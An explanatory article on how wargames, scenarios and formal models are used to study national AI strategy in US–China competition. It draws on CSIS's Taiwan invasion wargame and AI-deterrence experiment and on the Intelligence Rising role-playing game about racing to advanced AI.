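# Simulating national AI strategy under great-power competition: games, scenarios and what they can show

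## What games, scenarios and models are, and what each can show

Governments, research institutes and AI companies use role-playing games, written scenarios and mathematical models to work out how a country should act while the United States and China compete over advanced artificial intelligence. Much of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, although definitions vary between exercises. The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI at RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners.

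A government in this position can accelerate its own AI development in the hope of arriving first, try to slow its rival by restricting exports of the advanced chips needed for AI training, or seek an agreement with the rival to limit the work. A country that cannot match either great power has to choose between depending on an ally's systems and paying to build its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States become resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever path the technology takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Officials already face some of these choices. In September 2026, *Sharper* (2026), a digest from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), listed two pending American decisions: whether and how to restrict China's access to advanced chips,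 and how to regulate Chinese open-source models.

No country has lived through the arrival of AGI, so there is no record of what happened to the first country to build it, to the second, or to their neighbours. For this reason, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that historical analogies have limited value. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) adds that there has been comparatively little rigorous study of how AGI would affect US–China competition. Games, scenarios and models fill these gaps with invented evidence. Their findings may come from the world, the people who played, or the designers' assumptions, and the reader has to work out which.

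### One announcement, four methods

Suppose that China's government announces a crash programme to build AGI within two years, and the American president's advisers must recommend a response.

A scenario describes a course of events that might follow from stated assumptions. For example, Washington might tighten chip controls in the spring, Chinese spies might steal an American model in the summer, and the two navies might confront each other by winter. A scenario has no players, so the author chooses every event. This forces the author to think about order and timing, but the reader sees only the paths that the author thought of or preferred. Some scenarios are openly written to support an argument. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures for AI leadership in support of the American AI company's view that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China.

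In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers and discuss how to respond to a scenario, usually over a few turns. A facilitator would read out the Chinese announcement, and players in the roles of cabinet members would argue over what to advise. The exercise mostly shows which options players turn to and what they have to believe to prefer one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises RAND has run on a similar premise.

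A wargame is a game of conflict or rivalry in which the players' decisions change what happens next. For example, one team might play the United States and another China. If the American team tightens chip controls, the Chinese team can retaliate, and the American team's next turn starts from the result of both moves. Some sources define the term more broadly. The US military's planning manual, as quoted in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), requires only that people "make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions", and *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) counts most tabletop exercises as qualitative wargames.

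A formal model is a set of equations or payoffs from which outcomes follow, with no human players. In a very small model of the crash programme, for example, each country either races or holds back. The winner of a race gains 10 and the loser loses 10. The risk of accidents lowers each country's payoff by 2 if one country races and by 4 if both do. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the gains and losses cancel on average and each country's expected payoff is −4. The table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

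| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 0, 0 | −12, 8 |
| United States races | 8, −12 | −4, −4 |

The United States scores higher by racing, whatever China does. If China holds back, racing gives the United States 8 instead of 0; if China races, it gives −4 instead of −12. The same is true for China, so both race and both get −4, although both could have had 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result follows with certainty from the numbers used here, which are made up.

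Real models are more careful, but the difficulty remains. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) points out that modellers often assume perfect rationality or perfect information, and can then get "perfect, but perfectly inhuman results". A RAND payoff model of an AGI race suggests that the incentives favour faster development until countries design ways to coordinate, with the caveat that it does not capture the full complexity of present-day racing. The game designer Volko Ruhnke argues that games are also models, purposeful simplifications of how people interact, except that human players stand in for the human parts. Ruhnke thinks people tend to simulate other people well. Players also bring habits and stereotypes that an equation does not have.

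All four methods assume that the announcement takes place. The policy researcher Kyle Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. If Chan is right, an exercise that opens with a Chinese crash programme would not describe the present world, even if it were excellent in every other respect.

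Games and scenarios were used to study military strategy long before they were applied to AI. RAND has made tabletop wargames for Pentagon policymakers since the 1950s, according to The Washington Times (2020), and its Social Sciences Division developed political-military games during the Cold War. RAND strategist Herman Kahn wrote scenarios of how a nuclear war might start and proceed, which, like a race to advanced AI, had no precedent. More recently, the writers of the 2018 American defence strategy played one RAND game, Hedgemony, about 30 times. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) dates the first role-play about AI strategy to July 2017 and credits it to the researchers Cotton-Barratt, Page and Avin. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, came out of the same line of work.

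### The parts of a game

Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, defined a game in an interview with UC Berkeley's Risk and Security Lab as an event in which human players make decisions in a contested environment and then experience the consequences. She distinguishes games from workshops, where experts say what they think might happen but take on no role. The contest can be a war or just friction between two departments of one government.

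Game designers first choose the roles. In the crash-programme game, they have to decide whether China is one player or several, and whether to include AI companies and European governments. A game without a European role cannot provide evidence about what Europe would do.

Information is what each player knows. For example, only the Chinese team might know that its programme is six months behind schedule, or both teams might submit their moves in secret. Players can also infer things from the briefing that the designer did not intend. When Reddie and several co-authors built SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation between fictional countries, players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, though the map had no such labels.

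Players may choose from a fixed menu of moves or make any move they can describe. A menu makes it easy to compare runs, where a run is one complete playing of a game or one execution of a simulation. But if the menu doesn't include a treaty, no run will end in one. Each turn represents the time that passes between decisions, and a turn that represents a year leaves room for diplomacy that a one-day turn may not.

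Adjudication means deciding what effect a player's action has, using rules, dice, a computer model or the facilitator's judgement. In Island Intercept, a wargame about cyberattacks in a conflict over Taiwan, an umpire rolls dice, and each side holds cards that give the cost of an attack and its likelihood of success. When facilitators rely on judgement, their own beliefs about the world shape the outcome. If a facilitator believes that chip controls barely work, the American team's controls will have little effect in the game.

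Parameters are the quantities the designer fixes, such as the speed of AI progress or the size of the first-mover advantage. A first-mover advantage is the lasting benefit a country supposedly gains by developing AGI before its rival, such as the 10 in the small model above.

Reddie and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off in game design between realism, player engagement and usefulness for analysis. More realistic detail makes it harder to isolate a cause. A simpler game measures one thing more cleanly but may bore players into careless moves. The International Crisis War Game, which tests how cyberattacks on nuclear command systems affect the chance of nuclear war, is designed mainly for analysis. Despite its name, it works as a tabletop exercise, in which expert players respond over three hours to a fictional adversary whose behaviour is scripted. Their choices in the first round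 do not affect the second.

### Calibration, validation and sensitivity analysis

One parameter of the crash-programme game is the delay that American chip controls impose on Chinese developers. The designer calibrates this parameter by setting it to match evidence from outside the game. For instance, the designer might compare how far Chinese models trailed American ones before and after earlier controls, using releases up to the end of 2024, and settle on six months. To validate the game, the designer checks whether it reproduces events that were not used to build it, for instance whether a six-month delay gives roughly the right dates for the models of 2025 and 2026. Sensitivity analysis means changing one assumption at a time, such as setting the delay to zero and then to 18 months, to see whether the result changes.

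These procedures test different things, so a design that passes one still needs to be checked with the others. A delay calibrated to past data may be wrong next year. Getting release dates right is no reason to trust a game's results on naval escalation. Sensitivity analysis shows how much an assumption affects the results, but not which value is correct.

Changing a single figure in the payoff table can change each country's best choice. If the prize for winning falls from 10 to 1 and nothing else changes, holding back becomes the better choice for both countries, whatever the other does. The switch happens at a prize of 2. If the prize stays at 10 but the cost of a two-sided race rises from 4 to 14, each country wants to race only when the other does not. The same model can therefore produce a race, mutual restraint or a game of chicken, depending on quantities that nobody has measured.

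Calibration is especially hard for AGI because, as Sarma and colleagues note, there are no AGI forecasts with known outcomes against which to check a method. Expert opinion is an unreliable substitute. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey held the year before, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording a question about the same milestone could shift the answer by ten to 15 years. Many other forecasts now give much earlier dates. A designer who uses "the expert view" as a parameter has therefore made a major choice before the game starts. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent critics challenge the core assumptions of influential models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes as they become known. Sensitivity analysis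 is expensive with human players, since each changed assumption needs new runs and usually new people.

### What a policy game is for

Bartels distinguishes four purposes for policy games, based on whether the game is about understanding a problem or trying out solutions, and whether its evidence is for the people involved in the game or has to persuade outsiders.

Games that explore a system draw out how experts think a problem works. With the crash programme, a loose conversation among chip specialists, diplomats and officers might reveal that they disagree about whether stolen models would help China. Games that seek new options are closer to brainstorming, and a useful run produces a response nobody had already listed. Both kinds serve the participants, and both need loose rules because the designer does not yet know enough to write strict ones.

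Games that compare conditions hold everything fixed except one feature. The designer might tell half the groups that China is two years behind and the other half that it is level, then compare their choices. Bartels likens this to A/B testing, in which companies show two versions of a web page to different visitors. Games that evaluate actions stress-test a proposed policy, such as a plan to cut off all chip exports within a week of the announcement. According to Bartels, these games can reveal harmful side effects that the planners missed, but they do not prove that the plan would work.

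A fifth purpose is teaching. Players in a teaching game learn what the designer already believes, whereas in a research game the designer tries to learn from the players. In an essay on military education, Bartels describes ten-minute classroom versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which students make decisions in a world designed entirely by the instructor, and larger role-plays in which students teach one another. In the larger games, the experience may firmly convince players of something false. Many AI strategy games both teach and gather evidence, so when a player changes their mind, it is unclear whether they have discovered something about AGI or absorbed the designer's view.

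A game's purpose limits what a single run can show. Advocates of gaming often cite the US Naval War College, whose games between the world wars helped to shape American tactics in the Pacific. Bartels attributes that success to decades of repeated play with varied set-ups, and to a permanent staff who analysed the results between games.

### From "this could happen" to "this is likely"

An exercise can support claims of very different strength, and a sentence in a report such as "the crisis escalated" could express any of them.

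The weakest claim is that something could happen. One scenario or one run is enough to support it, provided that each step is possible and nothing known rules it out. If an American team responds to the crash programme by sabotaging Chinese data centres, planners learn that informed people may choose sabotage, but not how often they would. Planners can then prepare for that possibility. Much of the value of gaming comes from claims of this kind. RAND's *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* (1994) likewise describes gaming as a way to improve understanding, not a method of solution.

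A firmer claim is that a result follows from stated assumptions. This requires a full list of the assumptions, a derivation that someone else can repeat, and sensitivity analysis to find which assumptions the result depends on. Formal models do this best. The table above is enough to prove that both countries race whenever the prize exceeds 2, but not to establish the size of the real prize. Wargames with written rules can meet part of the standard. If the rules dock points from any team that pauses its AI programme, "pausing loses" is a rule of the game and should not be reported as a finding. When a facilitator decides outcomes by judgement, there is no derivation to repeat.

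A designer who wants to show that a certain kind of player tends to make a certain choice needs many runs from the same starting point, and preferably a comparison between randomly assigned conditions. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano came close to this with a game on cyber escalation that Reddie and colleagues discuss. More than 250 students, officials, officers and business people each received one of four briefing packets, which varied whether the crisis began with a cyberattack and whether the player could respond with one. A few runs are not enough to support this kind of claim. If three out of four runs end in escalation, the usual 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 19% to 99%. With 30 out of 40, it narrows to about 59% to 87%. The runs also have to be independent. Eight people who make one decision together count as one observation, and Bartels reports that groups in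 escalation games often choose differently from how their members would have chosen on average.

Scholars disagree about who can stand in for policymakers in a game. Some hold that only policy elites can, others find little difference between elites and the public, and Reddie and colleagues leave the question open. Games also have laboratory effects, meaning behaviour that the set-up itself produces, such as playing China as a caricature.

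The strongest claim is that an outcome is likely in the world. Even a perfect experiment on the crash programme would supply only part of the answer, as the arithmetic of probability shows:

P(escalation) = P(escalation given a crash programme) × P(crash programme) + P(escalation given none) × P(no crash programme)

The game provides evidence only for the first term, the probability that a government would escalate after such an announcement. If that probability is 75% and the announcement has a 10% chance of coming, this route adds 7.5 percentage points to the overall probability of escalation. The 10% has to come from another source, such as intelligence on Chinese plans or testimony like Chan's. The 75% is also doubtful until someone shows that players behave as officials do when the stakes are real.

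Most practitioners do not go this far. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University that archives wargames, holds that wargames do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can explain how and why an outcome occurred. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises officials who want a number to use another method. Bartels (2017), in *Adding Shots on Target*, treats a game's result as a hypothesis that analysts should check against military doctrine, the past behaviour of the countries involved, other studies and the views of further experts. The most direct check on a game about an AGI race is to compare its result with what governments did, which is not possible until the race has happened. Parts of the scenario can be tested sooner, such as how far chip controls delay a rival and how allies respond when Washington asks them to join in.

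## Two CSIS wargames: parameters taken from data, and a controlled comparison

Designers of military wargames, unlike designers of games about AGI, can draw on records of weapons tests, past landings and aircraft losses in earlier wars. Two projects from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, show how good evidence can improve a game. The designers of its wargame about an invasion of Taiwan calibrated most of the rules to data. *Algorithmic Stability*, its crisis game about AI and deterrence, uses invented countries, but the designers randomly assigned players to groups so they could study what caused the players' choices.

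### A Chinese invasion of Taiwan

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) examines whether a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would succeed in 2026, which variables would most affect the outcome and what each side would lose. Most games on this subject take place inside the American military and stay classified. The China Project's *Wargaming a Taiwan invasion scenario* (2023) credits CSIS with making its methods, assumptions and results public.

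One side commands China's forces and the other commands those of Taiwan, the United States and Japan. Players act as military commanders, not as heads of government. Each turn represents three and a half days of war. Players give orders to aircraft squadrons, groups of ships and battalions, and then written rules and dice settle who finds and hits whom. The umpires use their own judgement only when players try something the designers had not foreseen. Most runs covered about three weeks of fighting.

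The designers based some rules on similar operations in the past. To set how quickly China could land troops and equipment, they used the unloading rates that American forces achieved at Normandy and Okinawa, late in the Second World War. Those forces had years of practice that China lacks, so in an alternative case the designers cut the rate by 30%, to match the British landing in the Falklands in 1982. For air combat, Cancian and colleagues chose a lower loss rate than the one in Assassin's Mace, a wargame that American war colleges use for teaching, in which two modern fighters that meet each have a 50% chance of destroying the other. They did so because in most past wars air forces lost less than 1% of their aircraft per sortie (one flight by one aircraft), and even in the Battle of Britain the figure was only 2%.

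No past war offers a precedent for a mass attack with precision ballistic missiles on defended targets. For cases like this, the designers estimated the probability that a single missile launches, gets through and hits, then scaled the result up to a whole engagement.

### From a test record to a sunken ship

One such parameter is the chance that a ship's interceptor, a missile that shoots down other missiles, hits an incoming anti-ship missile. Cancian and colleagues set it at 70%, based on American test records and several published naval studies, and thought it optimistic. A ship fires two interceptors at each supersonic missile, so the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. The attacking missile can also fail in other ways.

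| Step | Probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fails to launch or malfunctions | 15% | American cruise missiles in the 1991 Gulf War; 282 of 307 Tomahawks achieved flight |
| At least one of two interceptors hits it | 91% | Test records and naval studies |
| Its guidance fails near the target | 10% | 8.7% of past anti-ship missiles missed undefended civilian targets |
| Close-range defences or jamming stop it | 70% | Past attacks on warships that had no interceptors |

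Multiplying the chances of surviving each step gives 0.85 × 0.09 × 0.90 × 0.30, so about 2% of missiles hit a ship. The designers then gave the attacker and the defender each a 5% chance of a catastrophic error and converted the result into a table for a 20-sided die, which raised the average hit rate for supersonic missiles to 7.4%. Most of that 7.4% must therefore come from these adjustments, where the designers relied more on judgement than on records.

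In the designers' worked example, 24 Chinese bombers fire 96 missiles in four salvoes at two American destroyers and a cruiser. Four rolls of the die give one hit, none, two and none. The three hits happen to land on different ships, and all three ships either sink or can no longer fight.

In every run of the base case, which used the most likely value of each assumption, the United States lost two aircraft carriers and between 7 and 20 other large warships. The interceptors worked well, but the Chinese salvoes were large enough to exhaust them. The starting positions also contributed to the losses, because the designers had placed two carriers near Okinawa as a show of force before the war.

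The combat record of ship defences is much worse than the test record. In attacks since 1967 on ships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 of 124 missiles hit, or 27%. Cancian and colleagues therefore tried an alternative in which 25% of missiles hit. Weaker defences helped the United States, because China had far more ships exposed to attack. In the two runs with weak defences, China landed an average of 25 battalions instead of 37, and American and Japanese ship losses fell from 43 to 24. However, these runs also included at least three other changes that favoured the United States, and they ended sooner, so they do not show how much of the difference came from the weaker defences.

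### Which assumptions changed the result

The designers identified 25 uncertain variables. With only two values each, these allow 2²⁵ combinations, or more than 33.5 million versions of the war. The designers chose alternatives that were especially uncertain or likely to have a large effect, and usually changed several at once.

| Runs | Main changes from the base case | Result | Average American aircraft losses |
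|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3) | None | Two clear Chinese defeats; one stalemate trending against China | 270 |
| Pessimistic (18 or 19) | A key American missile cannot hit ships; most runs add at least three other changes | Three clear Chinese defeats; the rest stalemates | 484 |
| Optimistic (2) | Four or seven changes that mostly favour the United States | Two clear Chinese defeats | 200 |
| Taiwan alone (1) | The United States and Japan stay out | Chinese victory after ten weeks | None |
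| "Ragnarok" (1) | Japan stays neutral and China neutralises American bombers | Chinese victory | Not given |

Cancian and colleagues give both 18 and 19 as the number of pessimistic runs, and neither figure brings the total to 24. Some average losses also differ between the text and tables. These discrepancies don't change the broad pattern, but the averages are only approximate.

The key missile in the pessimistic runs was the JASSM-ER, a long-range American missile built to strike targets on land. The designers expected the American arsenal of 2026 to contain about 3,650 of them, but only about 450 of a related missile made for sinking ships. In every base run, American players used up all 450 within a week. Public documents do not make clear whether the JASSM-ER can hit a moving ship. The designers assumed that it has some ability to do so, and realised only after several runs how much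 this assumption affected the results. When they removed the ability and changed nothing else, one run ended in a clear Chinese defeat and two in stalemates trending against China.

Better American fighters and pilots made little difference, because about 90% of the aircraft that the United States and its allies lost in the base case were on the ground when missiles hit them. This result depends heavily on the designers' calculations. Cancian and colleagues note that modelling, not play, produced the finding that China probably has enough ballistic missiles to cover every military airfield in Japan. The players' decisions made the results vary between runs. In the pessimistic runs, American aircraft losses ranged from 90 to 774, mainly because some teams rushed reinforcements to bases near Taiwan and others held back. In another run, the Chinese player tried to defend China's coast and invade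 at the same time, and lost the whole invasion fleet in one turn. If the designers had stopped after that run, they would have concluded that an invasion was hopeless.

China had not won outright in any pessimistic run, so the designers used the Ragnarok run to look for conditions that would overturn their main finding. This is a useful habit for any modeller because it lets readers see what they would have to believe to reject the result.

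### The decision to fight

The two changes that helped China most were the United States staying out of the war and Japan refusing to let American forces fight from its bases. The designers could not use weapons tests to answer these political questions, so they relied on treaties, official statements and the views of regional experts. They fixed the political conditions before each run. In the base case, the United States joins the war at once and Japan opens its bases. In other runs, the United States waits for up to two weeks or Japan stays neutral.

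Every run assumes that China invades and Taiwan fights, although in some runs most of Taiwan's forces are slow to react. Cancian and colleagues note that some invaded countries fight hard, as Finland did against the Soviet Union in the Winter War, while others surrender quickly, as Denmark did to Germany. They exclude Taiwanese morale from the game because an immediate surrender would leave no war to play. The teams also have no decisions to make about nuclear weapons.

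The main finding is therefore that an invasion probably fails if Taiwan resists, the United States joins within days at full strength, Japan allows the use of its bases and American forces have enough long-range anti-ship missiles. The runs provide evidence about the battle under these conditions, but not about how likely the conditions are. They also leave out other ways of coercing Taiwan. CSIS's later *Lights Out?* reports 26 games on a Chinese blockade and concludes that a blockade would not be an easy or low-risk option for Beijing.

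### Objections to the Taiwan game

Cancian and colleagues doubt that classified data would change the outcome, though they accept that it might refine some parameters. Critics may still object that nobody can model such a war accurately without it, but Cancian and colleagues add that secrecy protects bad numbers from criticism. For example, before the American air force sent the AIM-9J air-to-air missile to Vietnam, its projected hit rate, based on classified tests, was 92%, but its actual hit rate was 13%.

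The result also conflicts with what officials have disclosed about classified games, in which the United States often does badly. Cancian and colleagues suggest several reasons, which they call informed guesses. Some classified games stress-test American plans against unlikely dangers, and many cover only the first few days, before reinforcements arrive. In others, umpires decide outcomes by judgement, or designers credit China with abilities it has not demonstrated. These explanations are reasonable, but outsiders cannot check them while the games remain secret.

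The CSIS game is not fully open either. One of its authors holds a security clearance, so some of the models must stay private until officials review them. The report's summary also says that the same rules applied from the first run to the last, but its methods chapter describes slight changes after corrections from players with military experience.

Cancian and colleagues do not claim to have identified causes as an experiment would. They give the example of two runs whose settings differ only in the competence of Taiwan's army. If one team fires its missiles quickly and the other saves them, the difference in outcome may come entirely from the players' choices rather than the army's competence.

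### A controlled comparison

Experimenters deal with this problem by dividing participants into groups at random and changing one condition, called the treatment, for one group. They then compare that group with a control group, which does not receive the treatment, or with a group that receives a different one. CSIS used this method in early 2023 in two tabletop exercises with 29 players, who each had at least ten years of experience in national security. Benjamin Jensen, who had worked on the cyber-escalation game with four briefing packets, co-wrote the report.

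All the players advised Green State, a nuclear power with a treaty commitment to defend its small ally, Orange State. Purple State, also a nuclear power, had a maritime dispute with Orange State. The designers scripted Purple State to escalate in every round, whatever the players did, but did not tell the players this. They used fictional countries to make players less likely to draw on their views of the United States and China.

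The designers assigned players at random to two groups, which met in separate rooms, each with a facilitator. Both groups received the same briefing on the crisis, the military balance and Green State's goals, and only the intelligence estimate of Purple State's AI differed. One group knew how capable that AI was, while the other knew that Purple State used AI but not how good it was or how far officials and commanders relied on it.

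In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures, graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. In the second, Purple State fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four Green State advisers. Players then picked a military response and decided which part of Purple State's battle network to attack. A battle network is the system of sensors, communications, computers, commanders and weapons a military uses to fight. Players also rated, from 1 to 6, the risk that their response would lead to nuclear escalation. In the third round, they made these choices again after much larger attacks, which hit Green State's satellites and early-warning radars.

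The groups showed a statistically significant difference in only one of the six main comparisons CSIS reports, their conventional military response in the third round. Players who knew about Purple State's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave room for a settlement. Those who did not know chose a more aggressive but still non-nuclear response, and argued that a strong blow might end the crisis sooner. The groups did not differ significantly in the mix of measures they chose in the first round, how escalatory those measures were, their choice of targets, or the nuclear risk they perceived in each of the last two rounds.

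### Why an invented crisis can still reveal a cause

Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in caution, experience and everything else that might affect their choices. The designer can then estimate the effect of the missing information with a subtraction:

effect = average choice when the rival's AI is unknown − average choice when it is known

The invented parts of the story are the same for both groups. If the scripted attacks make every player respond two steps more forcefully, both averages rise by two and the difference doesn't change. The averages are poor evidence of how forcefully a real government would act, since the designers wrote the provocations. The difference can still be good evidence of how the information affected these players in this crisis. It might be larger or smaller in another crisis, or with players from another country.

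With groups this small, chance can leave more of the cautious players in one room, and even a large effect may not reach statistical significance. Suppose the 29 players split into groups of 14 and 15, and the true rates of choosing a forceful response were 60% in one group and 40% in the other. A standard test would detect this difference in fewer than one in five such experiments. With rates of 75% and 25%, it would still miss the difference about one time in five. The five comparisons without a significant result are therefore weak evidence that the information made no difference.

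The one significant result, from the third round, also needs caution. If knowledge of the rival's AI had no effect, six independent tests at the 5% threshold would still have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result. The players discussed the crisis together before choosing, so a persuasive colleague or a particular facilitator could have swayed a whole group. Randomly assigning individuals does not remove that influence. The result justifies repeating the experiment with many more groups.

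### What the AI experiment left out

CSIS draws a broader conclusion than this design supports. It reports that varying levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, and that its first-round results contradict the view that AI inherently makes crises more dangerous. But the designers varied what players knew about the rival's AI, and both groups faced a rival that used it. To test whether AI itself raises the risk, they would have needed a group whose rival had no AI. CSIS recommends adding such a group to future games, and others that face a rival with more advanced AI.

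Many researchers worry that AI could speed up a crisis so much that a "flash war" begins before people can intervene. CSIS replies that these researchers have relied on literature reviews and illustrative games without testing the claim, and that better information can also calm a crisis. CSIS also argues that senior leaders are unlikely to hand every decision to an algorithm, but its game assumes this. People made all of Green State's decisions and the designers scripted Purple State's, so the exercise could not have produced a flash war between machines.

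The designers also gave both rivals a secure second-strike capability, so each could retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that AI's effect on strategic stability depends fundamentally on this capability. If so, the designers held constant the condition that matters most, and players who feared losing their ability to retaliate might have behaved very differently. CSIS acknowledges other limits, including the small number of observations and possible effects of players' age, gender and type of experience. It also recommends adding the general public and more players from outside the United States.

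### The missing data for AGI

Random assignment would work much the same way in a game about AGI, if the designer could recruit enough players. Calibration is much harder. The designers of the Taiwan game could count successful Tomahawk launches, measure the parking space at Japanese air bases and look up how quickly the British unloaded their ships in the Falklands. A designer who wants to know how long a country would keep its lead after building AGI, or how much a rival would gain by stealing the model, has no earlier cases to count.

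Cancian and colleagues also admitted only capabilities that a country had demonstrated or had concrete plans to field. Players proposed imaginative cyberattacks, special operations and new weapons, which the designers left out unless they met this test. The same rule would exclude AGI from a game about AGI, so the designers of such a game have to decide for themselves what AGI can do, when it arrives and how much it helps the country that builds it first.

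## Intelligence Rising: a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI

In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies that compete to build "radically transformative AI", the game's term for AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge lists three aims on its *Intelligence Rising* page: to make such AI and its dangers feel more plausible to policy teams and students, to teach them lessons from research on AI governance, and to study how they think about a race. The designers class the game as a tabletop exercise meant mainly for teaching, although it also fits the definition of a wargame.

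Intelligence Rising grew out of free-form role-plays. The Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin had identified role-play as an important method in an earlier survey, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 early events with between 3 and 70 participants each. Players could attempt anything, and the outcome depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. The designers asked players to choose, about one time in ten, an action they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. From 2019 the designers added fixed teams, scores and dice, partly because patterns were hard to spot in games that had so little in common.

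### One turn

A typical game has four teams, which play the United States, China, the American company Alphabet and the Chinese company Tencent. Most teams have two or three players. A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour, and a session lasts about four hours. Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. It also has a stock of AI "talent", which in later versions combines researchers, data and computing power.

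The American team might want to slow China down and keep Alphabet on its side. It first negotiates with the other teams, privately if it likes. It then decides on two policy actions, such as restricting chip exports and offering visas to foreign researchers, and describes them in its own words rather than choosing from a list. The designers allow only two so that players have to prioritize. The team also assigns its talent to research projects. At least one of the policy actions must be public, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the designers' introductory slides for players. The other action and the research can stay secret. Every team commits before it knows what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves together and narrates the result.

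Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. A general language model, for example, brings one extra point of talent and unlocks automated propaganda, which is worth a point of soft power. Since 2020, the tree has had two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build either AGI, which in this game means a single goal-driven agent, or "comprehensive AI services", a collection of specialised systems that together can do most tasks.

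Dice decide whether an attempt works, and a 5 or 6 on a six-sided die counts as a success. In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it put into a project. If a single success is enough, the chance of success with n dice is

1 − (2/3)ⁿ

which gives 33% with one die, 70% with three and 91% with six. Successful research can bring more talent, and more talent means more dice, so an early lead tends to grow.

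The scores also help the facilitator resolve policy actions, but much depends on the facilitator's judgement. If the American team tries to nationalise Alphabet, for example, the facilitator has to decide how hard that is. The facilitator also decides how safe a finished AI system is likely to be, and facilitators have handled both questions differently.

A team wins if it safely builds AGI or comprehensive AI services, or if one of its powers stays at least three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if a team deploys an unsafe version of either technology or if the global stability score reaches zero.

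### A game that ended in war

The facilitator and players of one online game later published their recollections. The two American players wanted a treaty that would stop research into more powerful AI and make safety research public. Negotiations took six years of game time. Under the treaty, the US would police Alphabet and China would police Tencent. The players expected this to halt progress on the technology tree, until the facilitator explained that companies not played by any team, such as OpenAI and Sony, would carry on.

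The person playing China had played the game before and built up cyber power in secret from the first turn. One draft of the treaty would have required China to give up a point of cyber power and promise not to hack. China's player left that line out of an amended draft, and an American player, who was short of time, signed it without noticing the change.

When China came close to winning on cyber power alone, the American team told Alphabet that it would tolerate research into cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and researched human-level decision-making, which opened the way to AGI. It did so in public because its player did not understand how secret research worked. China responded by using three points of hard power to attack Alphabet's headquarters in California, and seven points of cyber power to disable its servers and block an American response. Alphabet had one unit of talent left,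 and its roll for AGI failed. A newly elected American president retaliated with nuclear weapons. China won anyway, spent years checking the safety of its own system and then deployed it successfully on the roll of a ten-sided die.

This run shows that a treaty can fail because companies outside it keep working, and that one secret exception can bring it down. It also shows how much the way a game is run and played can affect its outcome. A misunderstood rule exposed Alphabet's project and set off the war. The Chinese player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone military force. One American player wondered afterwards whether they had been playing a plausible administration or an altruist who had somehow got into government.

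### What three facilitators remembered

The main evidence from the game comes from *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, which covers 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who had helped design the game, facilitated all 43 and decided what each action achieved. They later wrote the study with Alexander Saeri.

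The study draws on the facilitators' memories. They were supposed to complete a form after each game, giving the main events and ranking the presence of 11 themes, such as espionage and military threats, but did so for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, they also wrote a report for the client. Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. Each then separately listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, what kept recurring in the games, and how their own views had changed. The three then met to group their answers on virtual sticky notes and discuss them.

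Listing answers separately made it harder for one confident person to set the agenda. But the facilitators acknowledge that they had been sharing lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Some of the games had also been played almost four years before the session. The study gives few counts. It reports that something happened in "most games" or "quite a few", and "quite a few" could mean eight games or 20.

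In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Of the 35 games played in person, 34 were in Europe or the United States and one was in Singapore. The clients included AI companies, think tanks, insurers and universities, but the study lists no governments. Facilitators noticed that many players were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, and that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

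### Theft, blocs and late attacks

Theft was among the most common events. Teams stole research secrets or model weights, the numbers produced by training that let anyone who has them run the model. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, and the bloc with more cyber power could erase years of the other's work. Victims were often surprised because they had spent their actions on research and diplomacy instead of security.

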